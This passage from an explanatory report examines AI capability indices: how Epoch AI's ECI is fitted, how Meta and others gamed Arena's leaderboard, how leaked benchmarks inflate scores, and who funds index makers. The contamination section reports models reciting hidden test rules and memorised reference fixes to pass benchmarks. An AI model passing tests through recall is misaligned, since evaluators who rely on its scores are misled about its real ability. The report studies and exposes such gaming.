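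The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are defined as 130 and 150. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. The intervals also do not reflect some important uncertainties, such as whether the benchmarks are the right ones and whether a single capability number is a good description of a model.

The new method introduced at least one problem. The probability distribution it uses for scores can't produce exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. The choice of 99.9% matters because of the shape of the curve. Taken by itself, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 178, while 99% implies about 167. The old method compared percentages directly, so recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 100% would have made almost no difference. Tim H (2026) raised the issue in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive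 to how 100% scores are clipped*, 13 days after the switch. The problem will probably matter more as the leading models reach 100% on more tests.

### Who chooses the tests

The statistical model assigns weights only to the benchmarks that Epoch AI selects. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and leaves out Elo-style rankings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. These criteria are sensible, but another organisation could apply them and choose different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

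Overlapping benchmarks are a problem for the ECI, as they are for a weighted average. In school testing, IRT works with answers to individual questions. The ECI uses only the average score on each benchmark, because individual answers aren't available for many of them. Ho and colleagues point out that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in the fit, even though the split adds no new information.

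Two benchmarks that test almost the same thing have a similar effect. Suppose a model's maths results imply a capability of 170, its coding results imply 164, and all the benchmarks are equally informative. With one maths benchmark and one coding benchmark, the fit would place the model at about 167. With four maths benchmarks and one coding benchmark, it would place the model close to 169, so the score would mostly reflect maths. The credible interval would also shrink, because the method treats the four maths results as independent evidence even though they largely measure the same thing.

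Using 41 benchmarks limits how much any one choice can distort the index. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and refitted the scale each time. The estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This is good evidence that the trend is robust, but weaker evidence about the order of two models a couple of points apart.

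The index is this broad partly because it uses scores from tests Epoch AI didn't run. Some of these scores come from the models' developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, at zero. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

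The frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at that rate.

A single capability score per model predicted benchmark results fairly well. It explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. It also tracked a measure that wasn't part of the fit, the research group METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a science exam,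 explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Some of this agreement was inevitable because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

The most interesting experiment for policy is probably the one in which Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress to see how soon their method would detect it. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. An automatic trigger with that error rate would be hard to defend. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

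On the real data, the same method found a break in April 2024, when the annual rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This was a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 for an acceleration. Later figures from Epoch AI also show a large change. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

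The scale can also help distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computation when the training recipe stays the same. They concluded that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but the range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50, largely because the effect of computation on capability was uncertain. The estimate for Llama 3.1 was much lower than those for the other two families, and they could not explain why.

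They also checked for gaming by comparing models' estimated capabilities on nine recent benchmarks that at least one major lab had publicly reported with those on ten that none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of a similar size. This result is only partly reassuring, because a lab may report a benchmark without training for it, and an average over all models could easily hide a few that were trained to the benchmarks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models trail the closed ones.

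### Is one dimension enough?

The case for a single number is that benchmarks mostly rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But these correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2, so benchmarks that cover many years of models will tend to correlate with each other. The agreement may not hold among close competitors. In a narrower group of well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a negative correlation between mathematics and multi-step reasoning.

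Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. All its listed weights were positive, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it reflects general performance across the benchmarks.

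The second component was borderline compared with what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the name "Claudiness". The analysis had to fill in missing scores from similar entries in the data, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

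The pattern has at least partly lasted. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, which lists the work of the head of its capabilities tracking team, GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the software engineering index, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics index. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading, since two earlier 2026 models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had mathematics scores within a point of their general ones.

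Even a strong first component doesn't show why benchmark scores are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance, so improving it makes a model better at all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. The scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't automatically produce an exceptional mathematician. The difference matters to regulators because, in a contingent world, a high ECI would be little evidence about a dangerous ability that none of the benchmarks tests and no developer has worked on.

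Adding humans to the scale makes the problem much more obvious. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and barely better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, and no single ranking can reproduce both results. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI fitted an extended version of the model that gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one, and included nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark had its own mix of the four abilities, and strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

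The four abilities identified were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and an older kind of question answering. The best models outperformed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On puzzles they were probably better than average people but worse than experts, and on agentic work they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist.

The extended version predicted left-out scores far better than a one-dimensional fit did. But that comparison included humans, whose results a single scale handles especially badly, so it is weaker evidence about AI models alone. Estimating the extra abilities also required more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the fit gave inconsistent answers until the researchers assumed that expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every ability and that newer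 models in a family tend to beat older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still worse than average people at puzzles. The fourth ability was largely an artefact, because no frontier model had taken the old tests that define it.

A more modest solution is to use separate indices for particular fields. Epoch AI publishes them for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general index. A mathematics score of 160 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index also includes many tests that the general one leaves out, so an agency worried about cyberattacks has good reason to use it instead. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may have a low general ECI and still be very capable in its own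 field.

### What a point on the scale means

Epoch AI says that an ECI value is meaningful only when compared with other models' values. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

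*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even the equal spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Ho and colleagues' own checks give this some support. When they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, it fitted the scores just as well. Going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% under the S-curve, but the same gain under the straight line. The scores aren't enough to determine which spacing is right, so claims about how much faster AI is improving depend partly on the choice of curve.

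Scores can also change when the model hasn't. Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive, and it may revisit the anchors. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an earlier release and 147 in later data, though part of the increase may come from how Epoch AI combines results from different effort settings. Astra's score of 166 dates from before the Bayesian method and Fable 5.2's 174 from after it, so the 8-point difference may not all reflect progress.

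A legal threshold of 170 would therefore represent different levels of capability over time. A rule could instead require a model to score as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which means a score of 170 on the current scale. Changing the anchors would not affect this rule, but the distance would still depend on the benchmarks and the fitting method.

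## Arena and Llama 4: how a model ranking can be gamed

The best-documented gaming of an AI ranking took place on Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Although Arena's ranking isn't a composite index, developers could try most of the same tricks on one. A high place on Arena brought publicity, which was apparently enough to make some developers work hard for it, even though no law or public budget depended on the ranking.

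### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count if the visitor could see the names.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to Elo. Every AI model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$, and its probability of beating model $j$ is

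$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

Arena estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the one used in chess. On that scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 20 points only 53%. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

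The votes measure which answers people like, and people may like an answer for its length or formatting. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced "style control" to deal with this. The method adds answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items to the statistical model, estimates how much they influence voters, and removes that effect from the ratings.

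### A version nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. In the launch announcement, quoted by the blogger Zvi, Meta advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Meta second in the ranking. But Meta released a different version to the public, and testers soon noticed that it behaved differently from the experimental one.

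Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena added it. The formatting that style control measures therefore probably explains only part of the difference between the two versions. Style control does not count emoticons or a flattering tone, for instance.

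Meta had not clearly broken a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

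Maverick did much worse on the composite indices than on Arena. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points, behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 50. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th on the ECI among the 101 models it tracks from that time. A chatty version would have gained little on either index, since neither counted visitors' votes.

But the Intelligence Index was already sensitive to changes in grading. A few days after the launch, Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Maverick gained one point, but the smaller Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 without any change to the model.

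### The best of ten

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena, covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. A developer could see how each variant did and publish only the one it liked best. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome.

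Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating includes some noise because it is based on a limited number of votes. With ten equally good variants, the highest measured rating will on average exceed the true rating by about 1.54 standard deviations of the noise. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

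A margin of 21 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11, roughly what 1,000 votes would produce. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so we can estimate the expected gain from luck for other vote counts. These figures assume evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known.

| Votes per variant | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
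| 3,000 | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 7 points | 8 points |

Arena disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and said it would fade as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to estimate much larger gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena called the simulation's variance arbitrary. Arena's estimate of the gain from luck alone seems much closer to the truth.

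But real variants are not equally good. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. If the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 11, the winner will score about 35 points above the average variant. Of those points, 27 reflect real quality and 8 are luck that fresh votes would remove.

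Arena regards the real part of the gain from testing variants as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the aim is to please Arena's visitors, but this part of the gain is the bigger problem for anyone who reads the ranking as a measure of capability, since the variant that voters like most may be no better at mathematics or programming. A developer that can test 27 variants also has an advantage over one that can test only two.

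### Practising on Arena's questions

Developers also receive data from Arena, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can collect every question that visitors put to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena replied that open models account for 40.9%. That is close to Singh and colleagues' total of 38.6% for open models, which includes another 8.9% for fully open-source models.

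Past questions are useful because some are asked again. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see how much training on Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, replacing part of the usual training mix with it. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. GPT-4o chose between each version's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

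| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general exam, fell slightly. LMArena objected, fairly, that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not the live ranking, so the experiment can't show how many places a developer would gain on Arena. It does show that a model can get much better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without improving on a broader test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned a month earlier that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

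### What Arena changed

Arena has changed its rules to prevent what Meta did. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires written confirmation that a model offered on Arena before its public release is identical to the version released. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking.

Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled scores from anonymous pre-release tests "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If a winner has 1,000 old votes and luck has raised its score by 17 points, 2,000 new votes will reduce that gain to about 6 points, even if the old votes still count.

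Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several other corrections. Arena now limits how often it counts the same question, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which a visitor tries to find out a model's name. It also filters out visitors with abnormal voting patterns. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed it to publishing the votes behind the ranking from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce the ranking. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could plausibly have.

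Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing every variant's score and capping private testing, for example at three variants at a time, but Arena did neither. Developers can still test multiple variants, see the results privately and receive the conversations. Until at least April 2026, they could also choose the standing instructions for a public model's test, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), though the current policy no longer mentions this. Arena's changes deal with mislabelled models and most of the advantage from lucky scores, but a developer can still select for whatever voters happen to like.

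### Which tricks work on a composite index

A composite index makes some of these methods less rewarding, but it leaves room for all of them.

| Method | How a composite index limits it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A leak in one of ten equally weighted tests adds only a tenth of its effect to the index | The same training data can contain many public tests |
| Special submission: the developer enters a version that customers can't get | The index maker can test the public version itself | Special versions in tests before release or in results the developer reports |
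| Selective reporting: the developer publishes only its best results | A fixed list of tests prevents developers from leaving out bad ones | Private trials of many variants and a choice of effort settings |
| Training on lookalike tasks | Practice for one test may not help on the others | Practice for every test on the published list |
| Style that pleases judges | Answer keys and test programs ignore style | Tests that rely on comparisons, such as AA-Briefcase |

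Averaging is especially good at reducing the effect of luck. If nine equally weighted benchmarks each have independent noise of 3 points, their average has noise of only 1 point. Picking the best of ten equally good variants then adds about 1.5 points to the index, compared with 4.6 points on a single benchmark. The 1.5-point gain is still larger than Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead at the top of version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

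Private tests now make up 60% of that index, but to test a closed model, an index maker must send the questions to a server, usually the developer's own. Developers with models on Arena obtained visitors' questions in the same way. A private test therefore stays private only if the developer doesn't keep the questions or doesn't use them for training.

### How much leaked tests inflate scores

Contamination is easier to prove than to measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that used one model to prompt three others about the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details that must have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced the reference fix for one bug after being given a short piece of the task description.

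Such memories are especially useful when a test is faulty. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 often-failed tasks it audited, such as tests that required a function name missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden test required a detail from a later release of the software, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered that detail. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. Because contamination affected models from all three companies, it may have inflated the scores more than it changed the ranking.

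More recent evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in the current Intelligence Index. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the highest score on that benchmark. While solving the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions, it included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

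In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and it listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. A good musician might guess those ranges, and an AI judge counted the cases, so some may be false alarms. But guesswork would not easily explain the large difference between the two models. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that Kimi kept applying a hidden rule after they had changed the task to contradict it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, so if recall raised Kimi's score on the benchmark by 10 percentage points, it would add one point to its index score.

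Another way to detect inflated scores is to change familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on modified versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks may be harder, so practice or leaks may not explain the whole drop. The ranking of the two models stayed the same, though Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. But a rule with a threshold of 70% would have applied to both models based on the original tasks and to neither based on the modified ones.

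The strongest evidence of leaks comes from base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to act as assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives four base models questions from 20 benchmarks and lets them keep writing after they have answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same benchmark, along with the correct answers, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original.

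ERNIE had the highest average of the four models, 85.2%. Its average dropped to 68.6%, the lowest of the four, when every leaked question was marked wrong. Two of the other models lost less than 2 points each. Averaging 20 benchmarks gave limited protection because ERNIE had memorised at least a third of the questions on four of them.

Marking all the leaked questions wrong is a very harsh correction, since a model might have solved many of them anyway. The published figures also make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the questions that it didn't recite:

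| Benchmark | Share leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

The leak is certain, but its effect on the ranking is unclear. ERNIE scored almost as well on the remaining questions, so its true ability may be much closer to the original scores than to the corrected ones. But those questions may also have been in its training data, and the strict matching rule would miss them if ERNIE didn't reproduce them word for word.

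Finding no signs of contamination is not very reassuring either. A common check is whether a model does worse on questions written after its training data ends. *Test of Time* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that this drop could disappear for the same models when a language model transformed the questions. A regulator relying on this check could therefore approve a contaminated benchmark because of how its makers wrote the questions.

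## Who funds the index makers and what they depend on

An index maker can depend on the companies it ranks in four ways. Those companies or their investors may own part of it, buy its services, supply some of its tests, or decide whether it can test their models before release. An owner or a large customer could put pressure on the whole organisation, while a supplier can shape only the test it supplies. A developer that controls pre-release access can choose which version the index maker sees and when, as Meta did on Arena.

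### Arena sells evaluations to the labs it ranks

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and launched its first commercial product in September 2025. This paid service, described in LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, gives AI labs and other businesses detailed results based on visitors' feedback, along with samples of the data. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a press release from January 2026, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to improve their models.

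Arena's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that customers pay for what they use, so the income doesn't recur automatically. A large lab could probably cut its spending at short notice. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which labs pay to help improve their models.

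Arena sells labs information about what its visitors like, and its public ranking measures how much those visitors like each model. A developer that pays can use the information to adjust its model, so it may rank higher than one that doesn't, even if Arena treats every model identically. LMArena promises flexible pricing for open-weight models and nonprofits, which should help a little.

LMArena also promises to use the same method for all models "regardless of any commercial interest". This useful commitment covers only how LMArena evaluates models. It doesn't cap the share of revenue that may come from one lab or restrict what LMArena's investors may own.

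Much of the remaining funding comes from venture capital firms. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* names Felicis and the University of California's investment office as the lead investors in January's $150 million round. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a second round in October that valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). No leading AI lab is on either list, but Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Such investors gain when their labs rank well, but they would also lose money on Arena if people stopped trusting it.

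Developers also have some control over testing. They can withdraw an unreleased model before Arena has collected enough votes for a stable rating, but once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the process and Arena publishes the score.

Arena denies that this favours big labs. Its *Our response* says any developer may submit as many variants as it likes, as long as Arena has capacity. It adds that Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for labs like xAI and OpenAI. But the comparison leaves out Meta, for which Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants on the main leaderboard alone.

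### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is a nonprofit and gets most of its money from donations. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million (96%) of that, including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. Epoch AI therefore depends heavily on a single donor, which does not make any of the models Epoch AI ranks.

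Epoch AI has also had contracts or collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it has advised the EU AI Office and the British government. It gives no amounts and may leave out engagements under $30,000, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its income comes from AI companies. It also invests some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes AI and semiconductor stocks. An index that shows fast progress might in theory raise the prices of those stocks, but the effect on the portfolio is probably tiny.

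Epoch AI's most serious conflict of interest so far involved FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to much of it. Most people learned this only after OpenAI announced its model's results on FrontierMath. Epoch AI then acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It now lists the funding agreement for 2024/25.

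OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems doesn't show that it trained on them, but a developer can benefit from access in other ways, such as by testing several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best. Other developers couldn't do this, and readers who didn't know about the arrangement couldn't take it into account.

Comparing a model's results on problems its developer has seen with its results on unseen problems can show whether access gave it an advantage, but this requires many unseen problems. For example, if a developer has seen 250 of a benchmark's 300 problems, and its model solves 35% of those and 25% of the other 50, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 13 points. Even a fairly large advantage might therefore be indistinguishable from chance.

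Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence when it chooses partners. It has kept working with OpenAI on FrontierMath, and its 2026 projects include an audit of the benchmark's data. In the same year, it evaluated Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath, which OpenAI, a competitor, had paid to develop. Disclosure doesn't remove that problem, but it lets readers judge the result for themselves.

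Google DeepMind's connection to the ECI is closer. It funded the *Rosetta Stone* paper behind the index, and researchers from its AGI Safety & Alignment team helped write it. Epoch AI says that the index itself is an independent product to which it has full rights. The formula leaves little room for favouritism, because the code is public and the same fit applies to every model, but the choice of benchmarks leaves more. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic led the index in autumn 2026, so any favouritism towards Google was not enough to put its models first.

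### Artificial Analysis and its suppliers

Artificial Analysis discloses much less about its finances than Epoch AI does. It names eight individual backers but doesn't disclose how much each invested. Some have had ties to companies it ranks. Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross went to work on AI at Meta in 2025. Another backer is Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, disclosed Ng's investment and called the index "an important measuring stick".

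In its FAQ, Artificial Analysis offers access to its data, custom benchmarking and advisory services, but doesn't name its customers. Its home page displays the logos of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others as organisations that have publicly referred to its work, rather than as customers. The company describes itself as independent on both pages, but neither contains a conflict-of-interest policy.

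The suppliers of its tests are easier to trace. Artificial Analysis made only 30% of the Intelligence Index itself, measured by weight.

| Maker | Benchmark | Weight | Maker's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience | 30% | Benchmarking, data and advice |
| Stanford researchers and partners | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 25% | Academic and open-source work |
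| Cognition | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Coding agents |
| Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Scale AI helps developers train models |
| CritPt team | CritPt v2 | 10% | Academic physics research |
| Surge AI | GDP.pdf | 5% | Helps developers train models |
| Zapier | AutomationBench | 5% | Software that automates work across business apps |

Surge AI and Scale AI have the most obvious conflict of interest. Both sell human work that AI labs use to refine their models, so they could sell training data that resembles their own tests. A gain of 20 percentage points on GDP.pdf, or 10 on HLE-Diamond, would raise a model's index score by one point, which was the size of Claude Opus 5.5's lead when version 5 launched. There is no evidence that either company has done this. Both tests are public, so anyone could produce similar training data.

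Cognition's position is different because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and has trained its own coding models. It therefore wrote a test, FrontierCode, that its own products could take. The test also reflects Cognition's idea of good code, which is code that a project's maintainer would accept. That seems a sensible standard, and Cognition built the test with maintainers of open-source projects. But if labs compete to do well on it, their models will probably become more useful to Cognition, which benefits even if nobody cheats. A gain of about 7 percentage points on FrontierCode raises the index by one point.

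Zapier benefits in a similar way. AutomationBench tests models on jobs in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other apps, and Zapier's business is connecting such apps.

Artificial Analysis limits the suppliers' influence by running all the tests itself, so a supplier can't simply report a flattering result for a favoured lab. For GDP.pdf, it prepares the documents differently from Surge AI and uses a different AI judge, so the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable. For AutomationBench, it uses only private tasks. However, the suppliers wrote the tasks and the answers, so they know what even the private tests contain.

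Suppliers play a bigger role in a separate index for cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Cyber Index in September with an industry group, the Cyber Index Alliance. Two of the index's three tests come from Alliance partners, Collinear AI and the web company Vercel. Vercel's founder, Guillermo Rauch, is another of Artificial Analysis' backers. The third test comes from researchers at Berkeley. The other two partners, Nvidia and IBM, advise on scope and method, and both develop AI models. Artificial Analysis also benchmarks AI chips, which are Nvidia's main business.

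Advice on what an index should cover can affect how it ranks models. The Cyber Index tests whether models can find, reproduce and repair weaknesses in software, but it does not require them to produce a working attack. That scope suits a company choosing a tool for its security team. A government worried about cyberattacks would need to know what the index leaves out, and it might want advice on scope from someone other than model developers. Artificial Analysis publishes what each partner contributes, which makes the partners' role easier to judge than its customer relationships.

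### Has payment changed any score?

Published evidence shows that companies have had the opportunity to influence scores on these three rankings, but not that a payment has changed any AI model's score.

The study by Singh and colleagues comes closest, but it is about unequal access to testing and data. Its data end in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its paid service, so labs can't have bought their advantages through that service. A ranking can therefore favour large developers without any payment, because they submit more models and their models receive more of the visitors' questions. Revenue from labs has since grown from nothing to a large part of Arena's business, so the study is weak evidence about Arena's current incentives.

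Index makers have good reason to work closely with labs, because testing is expensive. Under its current methodology, the Intelligence Index requires about 6,400 task attempts for each model at each effort setting, and an agent can take up to 1,000 steps in some tasks. Epoch AI needed a separate $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026. If labs and their suppliers paid nothing, governments or donors would have to pay much more, and Epoch AI's reliance on one donor suggests that such money isn't easy to find.

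Labs also control access to closed models. An index maker that wants to publish a score on the day a model is released needs the lab's help, no matter who pays for the testing. If the index maker refused that help, its scores would be delayed and the lab would still control later versions.

Published methods and competing indices provide some protection against distorted rankings. Anyone can inspect the ECI's code, and Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and many of its prompts. When Meta's special version of Llama 4 came second on Arena, the released model's ordinary score on the Intelligence Index made the Arena result look odd. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra topped both composite indices, which would be an unlikely coincidence if OpenAI had bought its place on one of them. But comparing indices works best for detecting large distortions. Two unbiased indices can easily disagree by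 a few places, so a small favour would be hard to spot.

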